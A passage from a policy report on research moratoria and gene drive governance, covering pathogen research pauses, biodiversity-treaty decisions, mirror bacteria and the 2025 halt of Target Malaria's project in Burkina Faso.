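The last objection is that a later president can revise or cancel the policy, as Trump did with Biden's. Two very different administrations have now asked for screening, so abandonment seems unlikely, and delay is the more realistic danger. If the timetable holds, the second funding condition will be fully in force about two and a half years after the first was due to begin, and the policy calls for another review within four years. A statute would be harder to undo. For now, the IGSC's 17-year-old protocol has the longest continuous record of any screening instrument, but it has no legal force.

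## Moratoria: what was asked for and what followed

Screening lets most work go ahead, but campaigners often asked for moratoria on nanomaterials, synthetic biology and gene drives. Neither national governments nor the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted them in the form the campaigners wanted. The halts that did happen were much narrower. Scientists called some on their own experiments, and the US government imposed others on research it funded.

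### Nanomaterials, 2002–2003

In 2002 ETC Group, a Canada-based organization known for opposing genetically modified crops, asked governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials until an open, worldwide process had examined their effects on health, the environment and society. It repeated the demand in its January 2003 report, *The Big Down*. It mainly argued that nobody knew what these particles did inside the body and that no country had written rules for them, which was largely true at the time.

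No government agreed. Each would have had to stop its own companies from selling products that competitors abroad could go on selling, and no treaty provided for a joint halt. Officials would also have had to decide what counted as a "new" nanomaterial, years before there was a working legal definition of a nanomaterial. The proposal set no date or test for ending the halt, so companies could not estimate how long it would last.

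ETC Group still had some influence. In the spring of 2003 newspapers reported that its work had alarmed Prince Charles, and a few weeks later the British government commissioned the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report. The report did not support a general moratorium, but it recommended prohibiting the release of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land and water until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Britain followed that advice through a voluntary moratorium, while engineers in the United States, Germany and the Czech Republic injected iron nanoparticles into the ground. DuPont had ruled out the same use at its own sites. Halting it was much easier than halting a whole industry because few contractors did the work and the benefits were modest.

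In January 2008 the Soil Association, a private body that certifies organic products in Britain, banned manufactured nanomaterials from the food, cosmetics and textiles that carry its label. It could enforce the ban by withdrawing the label, but the ban affected only companies that had chosen to sell organic goods, and few of them are likely to have used nanomaterials.

In March 2012, 111 organisations called for a moratorium on releasing synthetic organisms or selling products made with them. President Obama's bioethics commission had already rejected a moratorium, and no government adopted one.

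### The influenza researchers' pause, 2012–2013

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would pause one kind of experiment on H5N1 bird flu for 60 days. Two laboratories had studied whether the virus could become able to spread between mammals, and an American advisory board had asked journals to leave out the details. The researchers still thought the work valuable, but said they wanted time to explain its benefits and to let governments and international bodies discuss how to handle it.

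No law required them to stop. But few laboratories could do the work, their leaders had signed the letter, and anyone who continued would have faced angry colleagues and nervous funders. Berg's pause before Asilomar had depended on much the same pressures. There's no sign that any signatory cheated, although nobody outside the laboratories was checking.

The 60-day pause lasted a year because governments took longer to write rules than the researchers had expected. On 23 January 2013 the group declared the pause over in countries that had settled their conditions for the work. Researchers in the Netherlands could resume at once, but those with US funding had to wait for the US government, which published its funding rules for such studies the next month.

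The pause was a real constraint, since it clearly delayed experiments that the signatories wanted to do. It's less clear how much it was due to self-restraint. By January 2012 there was public outrage and talk of much stricter control, so the researchers may have expected someone else to impose a pause if they didn't. The pause also didn't prevent publication of the two disputed papers. The board reversed its advice in March, and the journals published both in full within three months.

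### The American funding pause, 2014–2017

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and workers at the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

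The director of the NIH told *The New York Times* that the pause affected 21 projects and that the agency later exempted ten of them. Five of the ten concerned MERS, which was killing people in the Middle East at the time. The exemptions show that the first definition covered work that officials later wanted to continue.

The pause may also have missed research it should have covered. In 2016 the NIH questioned whether it applied to coronavirus research that the agency was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. The NIH decided that the research fell outside the definition, and critics have disputed that decision ever since. The scope of a pause can depend heavily on how an official interprets a few words.

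Unlike the nanotechnology proposal, the pause came with a plan for ending it. The government commissioned a study of risks and benefits, which ran to more than 1,000 pages, and asked its advisory board for recommendations. On 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, the NIH lifted the pause and the health department began a review process called P3CO, in which a panel of officials would review proposals for research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department decided whether to fund them.

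The new process was lighter than its origins might suggest. The department approved two influenza projects without announcing it, and the public learned of them from a report in *Science* in February 2019. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the framework did not make clear enough which proposals had to go to the panel. By then the panel had seen only a handful. The public record doesn't show whether very little research was risky enough to need a review or universities and funding agencies were not sending it.

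### Executive Order 14292

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days. Besides its instruction on DNA screening, the order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. An institution that committed a violation could lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

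The order defined the research by its possible results, such as making a pathogen more harmful or helping it evade immunity, whereas the 2014 pause had covered only three viruses. The NIH asked grant holders to identify any affected work by the end of June. Journalists reported that summer that about 40 projects had been flagged, some of them on tuberculosis, and that the agency had told researchers to suspend all or part of the work. Many microbiologists objected that this included routine studies of drug resistance.

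The replacement policy arrived in July 2026, about ten months late. Since the NIH director described some categories of research as too risky to pursue, part of the suspension seems to have become a standing refusal to fund. For the other categories, laboratories spent more than a year under a temporary rule that officials had expected to last four months. The order also cancelled a finished policy the day before it would have started, so for that year the country had a halt instead of a working review system. Privately funded researchers could continue throughout, as they could during the 2014 pause.

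### Gene drives at the biodiversity convention

Because a release could cross borders, campaigners had a stronger case for a moratorium on gene drives than on nanomaterials, and a treaty under which to make it. At the Convention on Biological Diversity's conference in Cancún in December 2016, more than 160 organisations asked for a moratorium on developing and releasing gene drives. The conference adopted 37 decisions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–17 December 2016* (2016), but no moratorium. Decision XIII/17, *Synthetic biology*, included a short passage on gene drives, which noted that earlier wording on precaution could also apply to some organisms that carry them.

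ETC Group's *Four Steps Forward, One Leap Back on Global Governance of Synthetic Biology* (2016) nevertheless counted the meeting as progress. That was reasonable for a campaigner, since the treaty's members had discussed synthetic biology for almost seven years and were now discussing gene drives too.

Two years later, in Sharm el-Sheikh, the members went further with decision 14/19, also published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*. The decision recognises both potential benefits and harms. It calls on governments to "only consider introducing organisms containing engineered gene drives into the environment", including in experimental releases, if the risks of the particular case have been assessed and measures are in place to avoid or limit harm. Where appropriate, governments should also have "sought or obtained" the consent of indigenous peoples and local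 communities who might be affected.

Saez (2018) reported the decision in *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* on the day the members adopted it. ETC Group announced that the United Nations had put the brakes on gene drives. Researchers were also pleased, because the members had again declined to adopt a moratorium and the text left room for field trials.

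Both could claim a victory because the wording is loose. Under "sought or obtained", one government could ask a community, be refused and still say it had met the condition, while another could read the phrase as giving the community a veto. The decision also has little legal force, and it doesn't apply to the United States, which hosts much of the research but has never ratified the treaty.

African governments probably did more than anyone else to prevent a moratorium. The CBD's members decide by consensus, so a determined group can block a text. In 2018 the African states argued together against a moratorium. A technology panel of the African Union had recommended that the continent invest in gene drives against malaria. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, about 95% of them in its African region.

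Campaigners saw outside influence in the African governments' position. In December 2017 they published emails showing that the Gates Foundation, the main funder of gene drive research on malaria, had paid $1.6 million to a communications firm that recruited sympathetic experts for an online discussion run by the CBD. Many African civil society groups also opposed the technology, so the governments did not speak for everyone. It was fair to criticize the payment, but it doesn't explain the African position well. Governments whose citizens are dying of malaria have their own reasons to keep the option open. If they change their minds, they can stop a project without the treaty, as Burkina Faso showed when it halted a mosquito project on its own authority.

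### Horizon scanning and voluntary guidance

In the same 2018 decision, the members agreed that they needed "broad and regular horizon scanning", which means regularly looking for new developments and assessing how they might affect biodiversity. Setting up a process took them four years. Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, reported that Brazil tried more than once during the 2022 talks to postpone the subject to the next conference, saying there was "no urgency to discuss this matter". The members still created the process in decision 15/31, the draft of which is the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2022).

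The process had one round. The Convention on Biological Diversity's next decision, *Synthetic biology* (2024), stressed precaution again but did not explicitly continue the scanning, according to Sirinathsinghji and Lim's *COP16* (2024). They called the decision "hollow", a partisan judgment, since they wrote for Third World Network and wanted a stronger process. They also acknowledged that some assessment would continue at a reduced scale, despite efforts to end it altogether.

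Part of the difficulty was defining the subject. When the experts met again in 2026, their report, Convention on Biological Diversity (2026), noted that the latest developments were hard to analyse because it was unclear which applications counted as synthetic biology. The treaty had been using a working definition for ten years, but that definition, "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology", doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular product counts.

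The 2024 meetings also produced voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive organisms. In its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research called the guidance "balanced, helpful and consistent" with current practice, and welcomed that assessors could weigh benefits to human health as well as risks. Because this praise comes from people whose work the guidance is meant to assess, it could mean that the guidance is sensible or that it is undemanding. Either way, a regulator who has never assessed a gene drive now has a starting point, which the 2018 conditions did not provide.

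By 2026 the argument had moved to what governments should build capacity for. The members were considering a draft plan to help poorer countries with synthetic biology. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) called on them to adopt the plan and make it a priority, so that countries could explore the technology's potential. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) called for the plan to concentrate on assessment, governance and regulation. The draft proposed building capacity for both.

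Delegates negotiated in Nairobi for five days that summer, according to O’Loughlin, in *CBD SBSTTA-28*, an account by a scientist at Target Malaria, the largest gene drive project against the disease. They left most of the hard questions open. In treaty drafts, negotiators put brackets around words they haven't agreed on, and the text of 1 August, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), is full of them:

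| Question | Options still in the August 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| The action plan | Adopt it, or only take note of it |
| Precaution | "Urge" governments to take a precautionary approach, or "remind" them to |
| New expert group | Set one up to study subjects such as AI in biology, or declare that none is necessary |
| Horizon scanning | Recognise its importance, or leave the paragraph out |
| Review of all the treaty's work on the subject since 2010 | Agreed, but with two versions of what should follow from it |

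Negotiators had not agreed whether to call the plan voluntary, although the suggested actions are already voluntary under its text. The review would be ready for the conference after next, which would be in about 2030 if the members meet in 2028 as planned and then keep to their usual two-year interval. That would be 20 years after they first took up the subject.

Third World Network blamed a lack of time for the failure to settle the major differences, and accused commercial interests of promoting unverified benefits. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity did reach a decision on synthetic biology in Yerevan in October. The Convention's closing announcement lists the subject but not which of these options the members chose.

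Between 2018 and the August 2026 draft, the texts became less strict about gene drives. The 2018 decision set conditions for any release, and the 2024 guidance advises on how to assess one. The operative paragraphs of the 2026 draft refer to the 2018 decision but don't mention gene drives or a moratorium. This change is hard to reconcile with the complaint by BASF employees, in *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals*, that the forum cares about little except precaution. But the members have never withdrawn the 2018 conditions, and a country that follows the detailed 2024 guidance may examine a release more thoroughly than the 2018 text alone would have led it to.

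### The conservation union's vote

Conservationists are divided over gene drives because the drives might save some of the species they want to protect, for instance by removing invasive rats from islands where seabirds nest. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, public agencies and more than a thousand private organisations, has argued about them since 2016. That year its members asked for a study of synthetic biology and told the union not to endorse gene drive research, including field trials, until the study was finished.

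At the IUCN congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members voted on two competing motions. They narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. They adopted a policy that neither endorses nor opposes synthetic biology in general, but calls for precaution and a separate judgement on each proposal. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025) welcomed the result because it "allows for continued research".

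A moratorium would not have bound anyone, because the IUCN can't stop a government or a laboratory. But it advises governments on conservation and helps to write the lists of threatened species, so its disapproval could have scared off funders and given cautious officials a reason to refuse permits. Instead, the CBD's August draft already names the policy among the documents that governments may draw on when they plan their own work. The vote was close enough that a later congress could easily reverse the outcome.

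### Mirror bacteria

The most recent call for a halt came from some of the scientists who might have done the work. Proteins and DNA can each exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. Chemists can make some molecules in the opposite form, which are of interest as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A few biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from such molecules.

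In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. They also asked funders to say that they would not pay for the work. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria might escape all of these, and the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade.

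Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota who co-wrote the paper, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Her decision is unusually good evidence of a changed plan, since she had a research programme to lose. In 2025 scientists and funders met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the problem, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Restraint still comes mostly from scientists' own decisions and from funders, as it did with influenza research in 2012.

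The remaining disagreement is about where to stop. "Confronting risks of mirror life", the paper in *Science*, supported continued research on mirror molecules. But some of that research, such as work towards a mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins), would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Ting Zhu, a Chinese chemist who works on mirror molecules, has argued that an organism that may be very far off is no reason to restrict molecular research. Others would stop well before the last step, since by then many laboratories might be able to take it. The objection to drawing the line early is much weaker here than for gene drives, because hardly anyone has proposed a use for a whole mirror bacterium that ordinary bacteria or chemistry couldn't serve nearly as well.

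### Which halts held

| Halt or proposal | Who asked | Who could enforce it | What stopped | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials, 2002–2003 | ETC Group | Each government at home | Nothing | Never began |
| Bird flu, 2012–2013 | The researchers | Colleagues and funders | One kind of experiment | One year, until several countries had rules |
| Pathogen funding, 2014–2017 | The White House | The NIH | 21 projects, then 11 | 38 months, until a new review process |
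| Gene drives, 2016 and 2018 | Campaigners and some governments | Each government at home | No known project | Never began |
| Pathogen funding, 2025–2026 | President Trump | The NIH and other funders | About 40 projects, wholly or partly | 14 months to a new policy, which may keep some work closed |
| Engineered wild species, 2025 | Some IUCN members | Nobody | Nothing | Narrowly lost the vote |
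| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Scientists, including possible developers | Funders and institutions | At least one research programme | Continuing, until someone shows it would be safe |

In every case where work stopped, either the people doing it had agreed to stop or someone could cut off their funding. Only a few dozen laboratories or projects were involved. ETC Group, by contrast, was asking governments to restrain thousands of companies that had not agreed to stop.

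This comparison may make the narrow halts look more effective than they should, because they were also easier to agree to. Researchers are more willing to pause for 60 days than permanently, and the White House in 2014 was giving up a very small part of its research budget. None of the cases shows a voluntary halt lasting when a large commercial interest opposed it.

### For and against

Moratoria make the most sense for irreversible harms, such as the release of a mirror bacterium or, to a lesser extent, a gene drive. A halt is also easier to monitor than a set of conditions, because anyone can see whether a release has happened, while judging whether a risk assessment was "scientifically sound" takes an expert, and experts disagree. Collingridge also argued that a technology is easiest to change while it is young. The mirror-life group estimated that it spoke up at least ten years before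 anyone could create a mirror bacterium.

A halt can also force officials to write rules. Both the flu pause and the 2014 funding pause ended with a new system of review, and neither system would probably have appeared as soon if researchers hadn't been waiting for it. But the new system can turn out to be weak, as the auditors found with P3CO.

But delay also does harm, and the harm is greatest for malaria. Suppose that a gene drive has a one-in-four chance of working and, if it worked, would prevent a fifth of the about 580,000 malaria deaths in Africa each year. Both the chance and the fraction are guesses. If they are right, each year of delay would lead to 580,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 29,000 more deaths on average. Someone who proposes a five-year moratorium should be able to say what could go wrong that would be worse than 145,000 deaths, and how likely it is.

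Supporters of a moratorium have a good reply: the sum only counts if the moratorium causes the delay. In 2016 nobody had a gene-drive mosquito ready to release, so a ban on releases alone would have caused few deaths in its first years. Bed nets, drugs and vaccines also save lives in the meantime, and more money for them would save more. But the campaigners of 2016 wanted to stop development as well as release, which would have delayed getting a mosquito ready. Even a ban limited to releases might have led funders to put their money elsewhere.

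Whether a moratorium makes sense probably depends mainly on whether anyone will learn something during it that could change the decision. The 2014 pause led to a large study, and the flu researchers had specific rules to wait for. A general ban on gene drive releases would rule out small field trials, which are the main way to find out how a drive behaves outside a cage. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* makes the related point that countries need evidence before they can weigh the benefits against the risks. Campaigners can answer that a field trial of a drive that spreads well may not stay small, and in the worst case would amount to a full release. That is a serious objection to trials of the most powerful drives, but a much weaker one for drives designed to die out after a few generations.

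## Gene drive research in the laboratory and the field

While governments argued over a moratorium, the researchers who could build gene drives wrote safety rules for themselves. The rules were voluntary, but they changed how some laboratories worked. Nobody is known to have attempted a gene drive release, so the rules have never had to stop one. The only project that a government has shut down, in Burkina Faso in 2025, had released mosquitoes without a gene drive.

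### Disclosure before the first experiment

Biologists began using CRISPR in many species in 2013. Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard University, realised that it would solve the main problem with gene drives, which was getting the cutting enzyme to the right place. Researchers had to re-engineer earlier enzymes for every new target, whereas CRISPR finds its target with a short RNA guide.

*Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) explained how to build such drives before anyone had shown that they worked. The paper predicted that many laboratories would soon be able to alter wild populations. It noted that a drive can't affect viruses or bacteria, because they don't reproduce sexually. As one safeguard, it proposed a "reversal drive" to overwrite an earlier drive, although this might not undo ecological changes that had already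 happened.

A companion article in *Science*, led by the political scientist Kenneth Oye of MIT, discussed the law. American security rules applied only to listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, so they did not cover a modified mosquito, and it was unclear how environmental rules would apply. Both articles were published on the same day to start a public discussion before anyone developed or used the technology, according to Brookings' *RNA Guided Gene Drives*.

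The method was published to help prevent accidents with it. In the interview *A single escaped organism is all it’ll take…*, Esvelt argued that secrecy would hold back useful applications and leave people not knowing which species to monitor. Secrecy probably wouldn't have delayed others for long either, because within months Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California, San Diego, had independently built a working CRISPR drive in fruit flies.

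Esvelt had written privately about his safety concerns to the few researchers working on gene drives, and not all of them replied. His group then learned that the fruit fly manuscript, meant as a guide for other laboratories, didn't mention safeguards or the risk to wild flies. Gantz and Bier had kept their own flies carefully contained, and they agreed to add the missing material. This is Esvelt's account, but the published paper does suggest extra safeguards. The case is rare in leaving some record of both what scientists had planned and what they did after a colleague objected.

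### Containment in the laboratory

Fruit flies live almost anywhere people keep fruit, so an escape could have spread a long way. After months of disagreement about precautions, 27 researchers published joint recommendations in *Science* in July 2015. Omar Akbari was the first author, and Esvelt, Gantz, Bier and Austin Burt all signed. They wanted every laboratory experiment to use at least two strict forms of containment whenever possible, and described four types:

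| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | The animals can't get out | Nested containers behind several doors, with one person handling all the flies |
| Ecological | Escaped animals can't survive locally or find mates | Malaria mosquitoes in Boston |
| Reproductive | The laboratory strain can't have healthy young with wild animals | Flies with two chromosomes joined together |
| Molecular | The drive can't keep copying itself in wild animals | A "split drive", or a target that exists only in laboratory strains |

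A CRISPR drive has two parts, the gene for the cutting enzyme and the guide that directs the enzyme to its target. In a standard drive, they sit side by side and copy themselves together. In a split drive, researchers put the enzyme's gene elsewhere in the genome, so only the usual half of the offspring inherit it. If an animal escapes, the guide can copy itself only in descendants that also inherit the enzyme's gene, which limits its spread.

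Two safeguards are much better than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. If each failed once in 1,000 experiments, both would fail in the same experiment about once in a million. A locked door and a split drive come much closer to that protection than two locked doors do, because one careless person can leave both doors open, but an open door doesn't alter the drive.

The group also asked laboratories to send each other DNA or instructions instead of live animals that could spread a drive if they escaped in transit. At first, these requests were backed only by reputational pressure and whatever reviewers and local biosafety committees chose to require. Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether laboratories complied.

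*Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments* (Champer, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that split drives and drives with artificial targets performed much like standard ones, so researchers could comply and still answer many questions with these safer versions. In 2024 the NIH added gene drive organisms to the guidelines it had first issued after Asilomar. American institutions that take its money for this kind of research must now review gene drive experiments and use a minimum level of containment. As with recombinant DNA, a norm among scientists became a funding condition, but this time it took nine years instead of one.

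The case for containment also became stronger. Some biologists had thought that mutations resistant to cutting would stop an escaped drive. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) tested that idea with mathematical models. In the models, resistance kept a drive from taking over a large population completely, but even the least effective drives reported by then were likely to spread widely. Esvelt, who co-wrote the paper, told *The New York Times* in 2017 that it had been a mistake to promote such drives for conservation. His own Lyme disease project, which aims to release mice that resist infection, was designed to rely on ordinary inheritance.

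### Rules for leaving the laboratory

In 2016 the National Academies committee concluded that there was too little evidence to support releasing gene drive organisms into the environment, but that the potential benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. The committee could only advise, and its best route to influence was through funders, to whom it addressed 13 of its 32 recommendations.

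The funders replied the next year with *Principles for gene drive research* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2017), which set out five principles on the public good, safety, transparency, engagement and training. Thirteen organisations had endorsed them. Projects that the signatories fund should follow national and international biosafety rules, report results promptly and have money set aside for consulting the people most affected. A funder can enforce these requirements by refusing a grant, which is a serious threat in a field with few sponsors, but the principles include no penalty for a funder that ignores them.

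The funders also wanted the research to continue. Wellcome (2017) records a meeting that March, three months after the Cancún conference, where speakers stressed the need to explain gene drive research more widely before the treaty's members met again. McMaster University's *McMaster philosopher leads the creation of principles to guide genetic modification* quotes Claudia Emerson, the lead author, calling a research ban "a terrible idea". People can sincerely want both safe research and no moratorium, but they have little reason to write a principle that might stop their own projects.

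In *Core commitments for field trials of gene drive organisms* (Long, Alphey and colleagues, 2020), 44 specialists, most of them from rich countries, made a more detailed pledge about field trials. They promised to agree in advance with residents and regulators on what would trigger countermeasures, to have insecticide and staff ready, and to publish their data. They admitted that the commitments were "not enforceable in a regulatory sense". The pledge covers only drives designed to stay local, or trials in places isolated enough to contain drives that could spread. It does not cover the release of a drive meant to spread across a continent, which would most need rules.

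The World Health Organization (WHO) had already laid out a testing path for all genetically modified mosquitoes in 2014, and updated it in 2021. It has four phases:

1. Tests in the laboratory, including populations in cages.
2. Small, confined field trials.
3. Larger open releases in stages, to find out whether the mosquitoes reduce disease.
4. Wide use, with long-term monitoring.

Between phases, regulators and developers decide whether the evidence justifies continuing. The WHO can't require anyone to follow this phased approach, but a national regulator or a funder can. If Noble and colleagues are right, campaigners have reason to warn that a self-sustaining drive may spread beyond a small trial.

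| Rules | Whom they address | What stands behind them | Sign of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, 2015 | Laboratories | Reputation and local review; NIH money since 2024 | Researchers showed that safer designs work, but there is no audit |
| National Academies, 2016 | Researchers, funders and agencies | Nothing, since it is advice | Funders wrote their principles in response |
| Funders' principles, 2017 | Sponsors of research | Their own grants | Spending on engagement and training |
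| Field trial pledge, 2020 | Those who signed | Reputation | None yet, because there has been no trial |
| WHO phases, 2014 and 2021 | Developers and regulators | National permits and grants, where these require them | Target Malaria worked in stages |

The number of signatories to the funders' principles later rose to 16. Roberts, Hackett and colleagues (2024), in *Taking stock*, reported "high levels of alignment" with the principles. Three of them had helped to write the principles, and most of their evidence consisted of publications, meetings, training and new laboratories. This evidence shows that the field did much of what the funders had promised to support, but it does not show that any funder turned down an unsafe project.

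Researchers have been slower to open their plans to outsiders. In June 2016, Esvelt challenged gene drive laboratories to make their plans completely public before doing further experiments, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Moralist Policing Gene Drives, a Technology That Messes with Evolution* (2016). The funders set up a group to study a registry of projects, and the 2020 pledge included working towards a global one. In early 2024 they were still discussing whether the field needed extra transparency standards, and had not settled who would be liable if a release did harm.

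### Target Malaria's three stages

Target Malaria began work in Burkina Faso in 2012 at a national health research institute. It planned to test sterile male mosquitoes there first, then fertile males without a gene drive, and finally mosquitoes with a gene drive.

On 1 July 2019 the team released about 14,850 males in the village of Bana. About 6,400 were modified to be sterile, and the rest were unmodified siblings for comparison. Yao's *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* reports that collectors recaptured 527 of them over 20 days, using nets in mating swarms and insecticide inside houses. The modified males died sooner and travelled less than their siblings. The team then sampled the area monthly for seven months and found no modified mosquitoes.

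This release could not have reduced malaria, and Yao, who led the field team, writes that only a mosquito with a gene drive could control the disease. The project had spent seven years preparing a test with no direct health benefit. A team that cared only about speed would probably have skipped it, so the staged approach did constrain the researchers. It also helped them, because the staff learned how to rear, mark and track modified mosquitoes, and the regulator could start with an easy case.

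The team needed a national permit and also asked the village for its agreement. Individual consent is hardly practical for an insect that flies from house to house. But when a village agrees as a whole, people can dispute who speaks for it and how much residents understood. In 2018, ETC Group released a film in which local people said they had not been properly consulted.

### The halt in Burkina Faso

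The second stage used males that produce almost only sons. An added enzyme damages the X chromosome while the male's sperm are forming, so few of his sperm can produce daughters. Only about half of the sons inherit the enzyme's gene, so the gene can't spread as a drive does, and the project expected it to die out.

Target Malaria (2025) reports that in July 2025 it had a permit from the national biosafety agency, a favourable opinion from the environmental assessment agency, and clearance from the health research ethics committee. The communities at the field sites had also agreed. On 11 August 2025 the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan.

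A week later, police arrived at the institute's laboratories in Bobo-Dioulasso. According to minutes of a later meeting between researchers and the science minister, cited in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025), officers sealed offices as crime scenes and searched people and vehicles in case researchers were "carrying mosquitoes in their pockets". On 22 August the research ministry announced the end of the whole project. The scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and a government team sprayed Souroukoudingan with insecticide.

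The ministry gave no reason in its statement, as reported by APA News (2025). It said only that the facilities were under seal, that officials would destroy the remaining samples and that technical services had dealt with the mosquitoes in the village. Burkina Faso's military government, in power since 2022, has been suspicious of foreign-funded organisations, so the Gates Foundation's money may have counted against the project. The government may also have been responding to opposition at home. Without an official explanation, future applicants cannot know what they would have to do differently.

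A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. One of its members, Ali Tapsoba, objected that the mosquito eggs came from London and Italy and called for safer alternatives. The coalition argued that a gene drive could wipe out a species, and that its effects on health and ecosystems were unknown and might be irreversible. Most of these objections apply to the third stage, not to the males released in Souroukoudingan. But the project openly describes its early stages as steps towards a gene drive, so opponents had good reason to object before the final stage.

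Target Malaria says that the local team has followed national law since 2012, stopped work when the authorities told it to and is still ready to cooperate. There is no sign that the team broke the terms of its permits. The ministry that supervises the biosafety agency ended the project 42 days after the agency issued the main permit. Permits and village agreement were enough to start the release but did not protect the project once the government opposed it. The halt also cut short the follow-up, so scientists will have learned much less from this release than from the one in Bana.

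### The position in late 2026

No engineered gene drive organism is known to have entered the wild. Roberts and colleagues reported that there had been no releases by early 2024, and none has been reported since.

Laboratory results are well ahead of fieldwork. In 2018 Target Malaria's researchers in London used a gene drive to disrupt a gene that female malaria mosquitoes need to develop normally. The drive wiped out caged populations within 11 generations. The researchers repeated the result in much larger cages in Italy in 2021.

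The most advanced work in Africa is probably in Tanzania, where the Transmission Zero project at the Ifakara Health Institute aims to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria instead of eliminating them. In December 2025 the team reported in *Nature* that its modified mosquitoes suppressed malaria parasites taken from infected local children. The mosquitoes carry half of a split drive, which spreads the modification only if researchers supply the cutting enzyme from another strain. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) slightly overstates the result by calling it a gene drive mosquito.

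In June 2026 Dickson Lwetoijera of the project said the work was still at the laboratory stage. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports his estimate that a release could be considered within five to seven years, after safety assessments and approvals. The planned pilot site is Ukerewe Island in Lake Victoria, where researchers are already studying the local mosquitoes. The island is only a few kilometres from the mainland and has a regular ferry, so a self-sustaining drive might not stay there. São Tomé and Príncipe, where a University of California team has helped set up a laboratory, is far out in the Atlantic and would contain a trial better.

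Africans disagree about whether to continue gene drive research. Fredros Okumu, a Kenyan mosquito biologist who has long worked at Ifakara, argued in Think Global Health in August that countries should run their own tests of gene drives rather than dismiss them because of rumours. Okumu cited an invasive, insecticide-resistant mosquito that is spreading malaria in African cities, and a shortage of money. Malaria programmes had $3.9 billion in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion. A cheap tool that spreads by itself would be most valuable when money is short, but the shortage is also a reason to pay for nets and drugs first.

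Another question is who should decide on a release, which the news site SciDev.Net took up in November in *Malaria control*. A village can agree to a release of sterile males, but a successful drive would reach people in other villages and countries whom nobody had asked. Roberts and colleagues found no agreement on whether some uses need regional or international oversight, or on how wide an area developers should consult. In West Africa, the regional health organisation, which belongs to the Economic Community of West African States, had helped set up a programme to prepare regulators across borders. Burkina Faso left the Community in January 2025.

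Some researchers have tried to share more of the decision with host countries. *Ethical Considerations for Gene Drive* (Kormos, Lanzaro and colleagues, 2022) had eight authors, three of whom worked in São Tomé and Príncipe, including two at government ministries. That is more local involvement than in the 2020 pledge, though joint authorship doesn't show who would make the final decision on a release.

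### Why no drive has left the laboratory

The researchers' own rules deserve some credit for safer laboratory work. It's much harder to credit any rule with preventing a release, because no developer appears to have asked a government for permission to release a gene drive. As a result, neither the conditions that the CBD's members agreed on in 2018 nor the 2020 pledge has been tested.

Unfinished science explains more of the delay. A drive that works in a cage still has to work in wild mosquitoes, some of which may carry DNA that the enzyme can't cut. Researchers also need years of field data to predict where a drive would spread and what else it might affect. But the phased approach also slows some of this work. Target Malaria took six years to get from its first kind of mosquito to its second, and spent part of that time on permits and consultation. The scientific and regulatory causes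 of the delay therefore can't be fully separated.

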